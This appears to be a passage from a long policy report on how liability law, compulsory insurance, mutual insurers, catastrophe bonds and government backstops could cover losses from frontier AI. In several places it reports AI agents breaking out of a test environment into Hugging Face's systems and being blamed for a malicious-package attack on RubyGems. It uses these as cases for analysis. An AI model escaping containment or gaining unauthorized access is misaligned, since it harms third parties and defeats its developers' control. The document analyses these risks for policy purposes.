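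Product liability law mainly protects people injured by defective goods, and it fits this case badly because OpenAI had not put the model on sale. Under negligence, Hugging Face would have to show which precautions OpenAI should have taken, with few precedents to rely on and much of the evidence in OpenAI's hands. Ramakrishnan's extension would get Hugging Face's claim to a jury, since a person who broke into the same systems would have committed a crime. Strict liability would be simplest, because Hugging Face would only have to prove that the agents broke in, which OpenAI admits, and how much the damage cost.

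Compulsory insurance would have made less difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI can afford the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face requested. The obstacle is that it is unclear whether OpenAI has to pay. An insurer might have helped before the intrusion by inspecting the test and insisting on better isolation. Under Weil's scheme, a court could also treat the intrusion as a near miss and award far more than the cost of repairs if it found that the same weakness could lead to much greater harm.

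Strict liability would be less help to the victims of the May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the malicious packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI says it is investigating. Until someone establishes whose agents were responsible, the victims have nobody to sue. One remedy is to presume that a developer's system caused the harm unless the developer can prove otherwise. Faure and Li warn that developers often could not prove that their systems were not the cause, would pay for other people's accidents, and might become uninsurable. They suggest a guarantee fund for harm that nobody can trace to a particular system.

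### The case for a mandate

A developer has no reason to insure against losses it could escape through bankruptcy, so it will buy that cover only if the law requires it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI, has called for such a requirement.

Trout also argues that AI developers face what economists call the winner's curse. If ten companies independently estimate the danger of releasing a powerful model, the one with the lowest estimate releases first and wins the customers, even if the average estimate is right. The market therefore tends to reward the company that underestimates the risk most, and a compulsory premium makes that company pay for a danger it has dismissed.

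A mandate also prevents adverse selection, because careful developers cannot drop out. It lets insurers demand more of their customers, who cannot go without cover if they dislike an inspector's advice. In nuclear power, insurers pooled their capital to cover claims from the public, so plant owners could not take that business to a more lenient rival either. Trout expects the same pooling in AI, where one insurer could fund safety research without competitors benefiting for free.

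Faure and Li are more cautious and would require financial security only if an activity could cause serious damage and bankrupt whoever is liable for it, and only if insurers already sell enough cover. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but a system can be legally high-risk without threatening anyone's solvency. Faure and Li give the example of recruitment software, which European law treats as high-risk because it affects people's dignity. In the hiring case, the $400,000 that each employer lost would seldom bankrupt a large firm, though the combined $2 billion could ruin a small developer that had to pay it all.

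They would also impose the duty to insure on one party, as the law does with cars. A car's insurer pays the victim directly and then recovers the money from anyone else at fault, such as the maker of faulty driving software. Other parties therefore remain liable, which they would not under Trout's exclusive liability.

Faure and Li would let companies meet the mandate with bank guarantees, bonds or their own reserves, because BP covered the huge cost of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill without outside insurance. Trout would not let a developer use a captive insurer that covers only its parent company. They disagree because they want different things from the mandate. A rich developer's own cash is enough to pay victims, but neither reserves nor a captive would provide an outsider who examines the risk with its own money at stake. The argument for making the richest developers buy insurance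 rests almost entirely on the value of that outside examination.

### A broad mandate or a deep one

Trout compares two mandates that would have very different effects.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
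| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Captives that insure only their parent | Allowed | Barred |

Insurers would probably be willing to sell the cover required by the broad mandate. They would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes, and learn what to charge as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through their captives. Nobody would study the worst risks. Deployers would gain clearer cover, but insurers already cover most small AI losses without a mandate.

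Trout expects an insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a handful of policies to hire specialists, model possible disasters and inspect its customers rather than wait for claims. He would also require it to have a strong financial rating, so that developers could not pressure it into charging too little. Trout's employer sells much smaller policies, so it arguably stands to gain more from the broad mandate he rejects. His prediction is untested because no country has imposed either mandate on AI developers.

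### Price, new entrants and cover that nobody sells

Insurers told Trout that annual premiums would be 6% to 10% of a policy's limit, so a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic has enough cash to pay that for centuries, but Cohere could not pay it because the premium would exceed its yearly revenue, which was about $100 million in 2025.

Trout would limit the mandate to companies at the frontier and perhaps scale the required cover to how much business they do. Weil's approach would scale it to what the model can do. A small company with a dangerous model would therefore need less cover under Trout's adjustment than under Weil's. Weil's version fits the purpose of the mandate better, since a company with few customers can still lose control of its model, but it could prevent companies without a rich backer from developing frontier models. Permitting captives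 would not help new entrants either, because large companies could insure themselves while small ones could not find an insurer.

The most serious objection is that insurers may not offer enough cover. Insurers told Trout that they would probably refuse to go much beyond $500 million, so an immediate $2 billion mandate would amount to a ban. Faure and Li fear that insurers would in effect license AI, since they could stop a technology by declining to cover it. Trout agrees that halting development this way would not be a real success. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they fail, threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly.

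That threat only partly resolves the objection. A government that orders insurers to share a risk cannot make them price it well, and their other customers may bear the cost of mistakes. A law could instead require only as much cover as insurers already sell, then raise the requirement as capacity grows. This would meet Faure and Li's condition, but for some years the required cover would be too low to have the effects Trout wants.

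Insurers might also lobby against broader liability, which would leave victims to bear more of the harm. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too. He cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

Ramakrishnan points out that when a developer investigates a danger, it creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Liability therefore discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, although society depends on them to do both. No choice of liability rule removes this problem. An insurer could make such investigations a condition of cover, but if victims' lawyers could later obtain what the insurer saw, the developer would still have a reason to write down as little as possible.

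### The law at the end of 2026

The American government favours liability over new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a House committee not to grant AI developers the liability exemptions he said they were requesting, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, which seems to have little to do with compensating victims. But OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI, which does bear on compensation.

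Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how it should share the blame with a customer who instructed an agent, so without further legislation the administration is relying on courts to settle both questions.

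Several members of Congress want to write the liability rules themselves. On October 1, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed making both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Insurance could cover some of the civil damages but could not spare executives prison, so it would not weaken the deterrent effect of criminal penalties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help a company in Hugging Face's position.

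Anthropic's draft federal bill deals with prevention instead. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. A judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request if it threatened to soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. Developers also pay insurers, but an insurer that wrongly judges a model to be safe has to pay for the damage it covers.

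None of these accounts mentions a duty to buy insurance. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Liability is one of the few areas where Democrats might agree with an administration that rejects most other AI rules.

The European Union has moved away from special liability rules for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. But a revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance,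 and only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

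## Sharing the losses among AI companies and investors

AI developers and investors could pay for losses beyond the roughly $500 million that insurers might cover for one developer. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, to pay for one another's accidents. They could also issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

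### An insurer that belongs to its customers

In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia, where fire spread quickly between closely packed wooden houses. Trout and colleagues write that the mutual also encouraged people to build in brick and improved the firefighters' equipment. Members had good reason to care how their neighbours built, since they shared the cost of every fire. Fierce competitors can also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), although they could buy cover elsewhere.

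Trout found that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals. When a mutual prevents losses, its policyholders keep the savings, so they have less reason to resist its advice. Members also know their own industry, so they are hard to mislead, and they can put pressure on a careless fellow member.

The main model for an AI mutual comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the federal nuclear regulator began requiring insurance for cleaning up a damaged reactor, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, provides this cover for every licensed reactor site. Its members pay a yearly premium, and after a large loss NEIL can charge them an additional assessment of up to ten times that premium.

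NEIL has unusual power over its members because a plant that lost its NEIL cover would break a condition of its licence. No law requires AI developers to carry insurance, so a developer that disliked an AI mutual's demands could leave. NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants, while other insurers pay claims from the public, with a further layer of cover that reactor owners share under federal law. An AI mutual would mostly pay for harm to outsiders, which could weaken its interest in high standards.

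Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) make the most recent proposal for such a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They propose that frontier developers put their own money at risk in a mutual that enforces standards, reviews incidents and pools money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to do this work, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong. AIUC, the AI insurer that Dattani and Kvist founded, sells the kind of standards and audits that a mutual would need.

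### How the members would pay

Suppose five developers form a mutual. Each has a 1 in 200 chance every year of causing a $10 billion accident, so there is about a 1 in 40 chance each year that one of them will. The responsible developer pays the first $1 billion and the mutual pays the other $9 billion. The mutual's payouts average $225 million a year, and it spends another $25 million on inspectors and research, so it collects $250 million a year in premiums. It divides all its costs among the members according to their size.

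After eight years without an accident, the mutual has saved $1.8 billion, ignoring interest. Then one member's model causes $10 billion of damage. The mutual spends its savings and assesses the members for the remaining $7.2 billion.

| Developer | Share of costs | Yearly premium | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $100 million | $2.88 billion |
| B | 30% | $75 million | $2.16 billion |
| C | 20% | $50 million | $1.44 billion |
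| D | 8% | $20 million | $576 million |
| E | 2% | $5 million | $144 million |

The assessment is almost 29 times the yearly premium. If this mutual had NEIL's limit of ten times the yearly premium, it could raise only $2.5 billion from the assessment and would pay less than half of the $9 billion it promised. An AI mutual therefore needs a much higher limit than NEIL's, or much larger premiums in its early years.

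The mutual gives rivals a financial reason to watch one another. If an inspection halves developer E's chance of an accident, the mutual saves $22.5 million a year, of which $9 million goes to developer A. Without the mutual, A would gain much less from making E safer.

Safety research becomes worth funding for the same reason. Suppose a $60 million research programme would cut every developer's risk by a third. It would save the five developers about $83 million a year in total but only about $17 million each, so none would pay for it alone. Trout and colleagues think this problem leaves safety research chronically underfunded, and that a mutual could solve it by charging everyone who benefits.

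Members of different sizes may find it hard to agree on a fair price. In the example, developer E pays $5 million a year although its expected claims alone come to $45 million, while A pays about twice what its own risk would justify. If the mutual charged by risk instead, each would pay $50 million, which E might not be able to afford. Charging by size alone also gives members no reward for being careful. Trout considers the American oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax on every barrel, an example of the type of scheme that creates the worst moral hazard.

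A large developer might accept some subsidy to keep a small, risky rival inside the mutual, since it would suffer from the rival's accident anyway. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another and notes that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of Three Mile Island. In return for the subsidy, the large developer would probably want a say in how the rival behaves. Suppose the mutual has five members and the two largest pay 70% of any bill. If votes followed contributions, those two could outvote everyone else and write rules that suited themselves. If each member had one vote, the three smallest could commit the two largest to paying their 70%.

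### One disaster for everyone

Shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, so a single wreck costs each owner very little. An AI mutual with five members could not spread its losses nearly as widely.

The mutual would help least if one event hit all its members, for example if attackers found a weakness that every leading model shared. Suppose each of the five developers owes $10 billion. The mutual must pay $45 billion, but it has $1.8 billion in savings and can collect the other $43.2 billion only from the same five companies, so as a group they receive hardly more than they pay in.

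Even an accident at one company could weaken the others' finances just as the mutual bills them for the losses. Trout and colleagues report that leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. They warn that a catastrophic failure could cause investors to sell and lenders to pull back. A developer that relied on new investment might then be unable to pay its assessment, and the remaining members would have to cover its share.

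The mutual could ask for bank guarantees in advance, or hold more of the members' money from the start. Either would make payment more certain but would tie up money that developers want to spend on computing. Trout and colleagues do not expect a mutual to manage alone, so they would combine it with conventional insurers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. They warn, though, that conventional insurers cannot supply most of the money. A mutual could handle a large accident at one company, but it would need outside money for a disaster that hit the whole industry.

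### Rivals, secrets and antitrust law

To judge a member's risk, a mutual insurer must know how that member tests and isolates its models and what has gone wrong. The mutual's other owners are the rival developers that would most like to have that information.

In December 1979, nuclear operators overcame a similar difficulty by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from one company inspect another's plants. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits these reviews with making the industry safer and more profitable. But unlike AI developers, who compete for the same customers, American utilities mostly served separate territories in those years, so an engineer who learned how another plant worked could not use the knowledge to take its customers.

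The article concedes that few AI companies would lend out their best people or risk losing trade secrets. It proposes hiring engineers who worry about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. An insurer can employ such people directly. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers claims from the public, permanently employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants and produce a rating that affects the premium. An AI mutual's own inspectors could read a developer's test records and show the other members only the rating.

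This would protect secrets but weaken peer pressure, because members would not see enough to criticize one another. Incidents may be easier to share than test records. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, engineers at other developers would have wanted to know which weakness let the agents out and whether their own test environments had it too. OpenAI could explain that without revealing how it had trained the model.

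Meetings between competitors also raise a legal problem. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint body to set safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A mutual could harm a newcomer more than a standards body could, especially if the law made insurance compulsory and nobody else sold it. Its members could then keep a rival out of the market by refusing to insure it or by charging it too much.

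American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely exempts the business of insurance where states regulate it, but does not protect boycotts or coercion. Pooling losses and setting premiums would probably qualify for the exemption. A rule requiring the pool's members to delay their most powerful models might not, since it governs what they sell rather than how they share losses. A good motive may not save such a rule, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

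The mutual could reduce the danger by admitting any developer that met published standards, leaving decisions about premiums and admission to directors who work for no member, and letting a state regulator review its prices. Its staff could also keep members' release dates and prices confidential. These measures would deal with most of Gomez's complaint, but an agreement to slow down the whole industry would be legally much safer if Congress authorized it.

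### Whether members would keep standards low

Members of a mutual might all prefer lenient standards, because courts in negligence cases tend to judge a developer by what its rivals do. Suppose a new safeguard would cost each developer $40 million a year and prevent $100 million a year of harm to the public. If nobody uses it, a developer can leave it out and still count as careful, so the victims bear the harm. Once the mutual makes the safeguard standard practice, every member must pay for it or risk losing in court. Trout expects an insurer in this position to bring careless members up to the usual standard without raising that standard.

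NEIL faces much less temptation of this kind, because a ruined reactor costs its members the same however a court judges their conduct. Strict liability would put an AI mutual closer to NEIL's position. In the example, each member would then save $100 million by spending $40 million, so the mutual would have good reason to require the safeguard. Trout would therefore combine a mutual with strict liability.

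AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives another reason for optimism. American car insurers fund an institute that rates the safety of cars, and the article argues that the institute stays honest because insurers lose money when its ratings are wrong. But car insurers are rating other companies' products, while the owners of an AI mutual would be rating themselves and might accept a few more accidents in exchange for faster releases. A reinsurer that carried part of the mutual's losses would be more like the car insurers, since it would pay for accidents without profiting from the releases.

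Companies may also adopt strict standards because they fear that a government will otherwise impose worse ones. According to the Los Angeles Times article, this fear is behind self-regulation in finance, biotechnology and aviation, but the American government may no longer be able to make the threat credibly. Trout adds that an insurer might raise standards even under negligence law if losses were very high or unpredictable. Losses from frontier AI could well be either, but relying on that would be risky when legislators could change the liability rule instead.

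### A catastrophe bond from issue to payout

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the AI industry. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that frontier developers issue them, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. (Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he might gain from such a market.)

Suppose a developer wants $400 million of cover for three years. It sets up a separate company solely to issue the bond. Investors buy the bond for $400 million, and this company puts the money into safe assets such as government debt. Each year, the investors receive the interest on those assets plus a coupon of 12% ($48 million), which the developer pays. If no disaster happens, they get their $400 million back after three years, having earned $144 million in coupons. If the trigger occurs, the $400 million goes towards the victims' claims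 and the investors lose it all.

Investors put up the money before a disaster, so the cover doesn't depend on whether they can still pay afterwards. But it costs more than ordinary insurance. The coupon is 12%, compared with the 6% to 10% of the limit that conventional insurers mentioned to Trout, so a developer would probably issue bonds only after buying all the ordinary insurance it could get.

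The trigger in this example is a final court judgment that one of the developer's models caused more than $1 billion of damage in a single cyberattack. This trigger is accurate, but victims might wait years for their money. Reti and Weil also consider a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources. That trigger could have released money within days of the Hugging Face break-in. It might also have released $400 million for an incident that cost far less, and a developer that could keep the difference would profit from its own accident. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which the money goes into a locked account when the measurable event occurs, and a court later decides who receives it.

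Bonds could also pay out when total AI losses across the industry passed a set amount. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but a careful developer's investors could lose their money because of a careless rival. To keep rewarding caution, Reti and Weil would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon, based on an independent index of its safety practices. On a $400 million bond, each percentage point of surcharge would cost the developer $4 million a year, a modest incentive for companies that, by their account, already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

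### What the price of a bond could reveal

Investors who buy a catastrophe bond are betting on how likely the disaster is, so its coupon contains information about that probability. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of that loss, which compensates investors for taking the risk. If investors lose everything when the trigger occurs, then

*c* = *p* + *m* · *p*, and so *p* = *c* / (1 + *m*)

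where *c* is the coupon, *p* the yearly chance of the trigger and *m* the multiple. The multiple has been roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds, and Reti and Weil expect 4 to 6 for AI. The same 12% coupon can therefore imply very different probabilities.

| Multiple that investors require | Implied yearly chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, or about 1 in 8 |
| 2 | 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| 5 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
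| 11 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

Nobody can observe the multiple directly, and it is likely to be high for AI. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely brings down the stock market, whereas an AI disaster would probably also hit their technology shares. They would want extra compensation for that risk, which an observer could mistake for a sign that disaster is more likely. Reti and Weil point out that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that protection also costs money.

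Changes in price would be more informative than the coupon. Suppose the bond has a year left and a developer's agents escape from a test. If investors then demand a 20% return instead of 12%, a bond that sold for $100 drops to about $93. With a multiple of 5, the implied chance of disaster rises from 2% to 3.3%. Investors could also compare two developers' bonds with the same trigger, since the multiple should be similar for both.

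Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much, because the product is complicated and AI companies know far more about their risks than investors do. Somebody must assess the risk at considerable expense before a bond can go on sale, so they conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. (Weil is one of the paper's many co-authors, but the paper states that being listed does not imply agreement with all of it.)

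Reti and Weil partly accept this. They would require developers to publish safety data and submit to outside audits, and they expect the first bonds to be small while methods of assessment improve. Bond prices would add little to the audits unless investors noticed something the auditors had missed, which they could profit from doing. Reti and Weil also argue that if nobody would buy a bond at a plausible price, this would be a warning that the risk is higher than developers assume. The lack of buyers might equally mean that investors did not understand the trigger, or suspected the developer of selling the bond because it knew something they didn't.

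The bond's price would reveal little about the most extreme events, even if investors were well informed. The bond in the example pays the same $400 million whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion, so its price depends only on the chance of damage passing $1 billion. A second bond with a $10 billion trigger would help show how much of that chance comes from disasters above $10 billion. No bond could price the risk of human extinction, for the same reason that insurance could not.

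The market's small size is another limit. According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, which they attribute to the high cost of setting aside the full amount in advance. The reinsurer in the earlier pricing example backed $20 billion of cover with $3 billion, while bonds for the same cover would need the whole $20 billion. A small market can still produce useful prices, but if few investors trade, one large sale may move the price even when there is no news about the risk.

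Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, and they think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. A mutual could issue such bonds to raise money from outside the industry for a disaster that hits all its members at once. In the earlier example, a $400 million bond would replace about an eighteenth of the $7.2 billion assessment. Bonds worth $5 billion would replace more than two-thirds of it, but at a 12% coupon they would cost $600 million a year, more than twice what the five members pay in premiums.

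## How existing government backstops work

A mutual insurer and bond investors might raise several billion dollars after an AI accident. If the damage ran to hundreds of billions, only a government could pay for it, and it could decide beforehand whether to promise to do so. The United States and Britain have faced that choice over nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and settled on three different arrangements.

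### Nuclear power: a limit on what owners owe

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to attract private investment in nuclear power. The act limits how much a plant's owner can owe the public after an accident. In return, owners must arrange a large sum in advance to compensate victims. The act now runs through 2065.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, gives the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the limit, whereas insurers talked of 6% to 10% for a frontier AI developer. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which makes a second layer of about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed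 both layers, the owners owe up to another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, which brings total cover to just over $16 billion.

Older accounts put the total at about $13 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2018) gave the maximum assessment as $121.3 million for each of 102 reactors, or $12.4 billion. The assessment has since risen with inflation, but closures have left fewer reactors to pay it.

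The table shows who would pay for accidents of three sizes.

| Who pays | $400 million of damage | $10 billion | $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurers | $400 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | nothing | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | nothing | nothing | $13.7 billion |

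The second layer is a promise by the owners to pay only after an accident, rather than a fund. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as self-insurance by the nuclear industry. The owners pay in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society, so victims of a $10 billion accident might wait years for part of their money unless somebody advanced it.

Above $16 billion, the law does not guarantee victims any federal money. According to the NRC, Congress is committed only to deciding whether they need further disaster relief. Trout nevertheless cites the nuclear scheme as a precedent for government indemnification, a promise to pay what somebody else owes. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2018 that the NRC indemnifies reactor owners against damage awards above the limit. That may protect an owner, but it leaves open who would compensate the victims. The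 history adds to the confusion, because the 1957 law did promise $500 million in federal money on top of $60 million of private insurance. Congress later replaced the federal portion with the assessments on owners.

The worst American reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payouts far below these amounts. Insurers had $140 million available in the first layer at the time. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the other reactor owners paid nothing towards claims from the public.

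Because claims from nuclear accidents go through Price-Anderson, every American property and liability policy excludes them. If a $30 billion accident made a family's house uninhabitable, the family could not claim from its own insurer whatever the scheme failed to pay.

### American terrorism insurance: free reinsurance with conditions

Most commercial policies covered the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices. Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress feared that construction and property sales would stall, because lenders want a building to be insured before they finance it.

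The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer their commercial customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, though insurers can choose the price and customers can refuse. In exchange, the federal government reinsures part of the risk and charges nothing in advance.

The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies the event as an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, must generally cause damage in the United States, and must be an attempt by one or more people to coerce the public or the government. It must also cause at least $5 million in losses. An insurer cannot know whether the government will share its losses until the Treasury Secretary decides.

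Even then, the government pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year in the kinds of insurance the law covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%. For example, an insurer with $5 billion of these premiums has a deductible of $1 billion. If an attack costs it $3 billion, it pays the first $1 billion and $400 million of the rest, and the government pays $1.6 billion. Once total losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more.

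How much of a large loss reaches the government depends mainly on how many insurers share it. Insurers earned $327 billion in eligible premiums in 2025, so their deductibles for 2026 total about $65 billion. A $100 billion loss from an attack might fall on all insurers in proportion to their premiums, or only on a group that earns a tenth of the premiums.

| Who pays | Loss spread over all insurers | Loss concentrated on a tenth of the market |
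|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $65.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Insurers' 20% of the rest | $6.9 billion | $18.7 billion |
| Government's 80% of the rest | $27.7 billion | $74.8 billion |

The government would therefore pay much less for a loss that hit every insurer at once than for an equally large loss in one city. This suits terrorism, where a bomb may destroy a few very expensive buildings, but it gives insurers less help with a failure in widely used software. The U.S. Department of the Treasury used about two million policies from 61 insurers to model a cyberattack that spreads through a common operating system. The modelled loss was $3.3 billion in a 1-in-100 year and $49 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year, but some insurers with large deductibles might receive nothing.

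Coverage also depends on the attacker's motive. The programme can cover a cyberattack, but not one by a gang that only wants ransom money. It would not cover losses from a faulty update, or from an AI agent that attacked a company on its own initiative.

The government may later recover its money through a surcharge that insurers add to their commercial policies and pass on to the Treasury. This is called recoupment. It is compulsory if the industry's own payments stay below a set amount, $58.7 billion for 2026, and the government must then collect 140% of the amount subject to recoupment. In the example of the single insurer, the government would collect $2.24 billion for the $1.6 billion it had paid, which is a surcharge of about 0.7% if spread over one year's eligible premiums. If insurers have paid more than the set amount, as in the middle column of the table, the Secretary can decide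 whether to recover anything.

The federal terrorism insurance programme has never paid a claim, because no Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism. On September 28, the Senate voted to extend the programme from the end of 2027 to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House had passed its own extension in June, which would tighten the deadlines for certification (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). The two versions also differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so at the end of September the chambers still had to agree on a single text.

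### Pool Re: a mutual that pays for its guarantee

Britain's terrorism insurance market failed nine years before America's. In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, and reinsurers then withdrew terrorism cover for commercial property. Insurers would not offer the cover without reinsurance, so in 1993 they and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures its members against terrorism.

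A property owner buys terrorism cover from an ordinary insurer, which passes most of the risk to Pool Re for a premium. After an attack, the insurer first pays its own retention. Pool Re pays the rest from the premiums it has saved and from reinsurance it has bought. If that money runs out, the British Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it still needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. The Treasury also decides whether to certify an event as an act of terrorism. If it refuses, a tribunal can overrule it, a remedy that American insurers lack.

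Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee every year, even if there is no attack. Its members therefore bear some of the cost in advance and can pass it on to the owners of insured buildings. American insurers pass on a cost only after an attack, and they must pass it on to customers whether or not they bought terrorism cover.

Saving premiums has also built up a large reserve, which pays claims above the insurers' own share before the state has to pay anything. Pool Re has paid for several bombings, including Bishopsgate in London in 1993 and the centre of Manchester in 1996, without drawing on the guarantee. This was partly because the worst attacks came early and were followed by many quieter years in which it could build up its reserves. A new pool for another risk might not get such a long quiet period.

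In 2018 Pool Re extended its cover to physical damage that terrorists cause through computers. It would cover a boiler explosion caused by hacking a factory's controls, but not the erasure of the factory's data if the building stayed intact. This limit keeps Pool Re close to the property damage it knows how to price, but leaves out the losses that a single piece of malicious code could inflict on thousands of firms at once.

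### Whether backstops brought insurers back

Terrorism cover is common again in the United States. The U.S. Department of the Treasury requires all but the smallest insurers to submit data every year. In 2025 about 75% of eligible policies included some terrorism cover, not counting workers' compensation, where state law makes it compulsory. The insurance broker Aon told the department that since the programme began, the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80% and its take-up rate had risen by about 130%.

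These figures compare the market before and after the act, so they cannot isolate the backstop's effect. The act also required insurers to offer the cover. That requirement alone might have restored much of the cover without federal money, although some insurers might have left the market instead. The country has also not had another attack on the scale of 2001, and fear might have faded anyway. Aon, which arranges this kind of insurance, wants Congress to renew the programme.

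Insurers' behaviour when the programme is about to expire is better evidence, because they might then lose the backstop. A coalition of businesses that buy terrorism insurance told the department that, as earlier deadlines approached, insurers had issued policies with "springing exclusions", which would have cancelled the terrorism cover if the act lapsed during the policy. An insurer that could manage the risk alone would have had little reason to write such a clause. The coalition also wants renewal, but it is describing wording that its members found in their own policies.

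The programme has done less to make insurance available for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Where state law allows, insurers may exclude these attacks if their other cover excludes them too, and private reinsurance for them remains scarce. Federal reinsurance is available only if an insurer has agreed to cover the attack. A backstop that starts above a large deductible can therefore leave the most extreme losses uninsured, because insurers still fear the part they would have to pay themselves.

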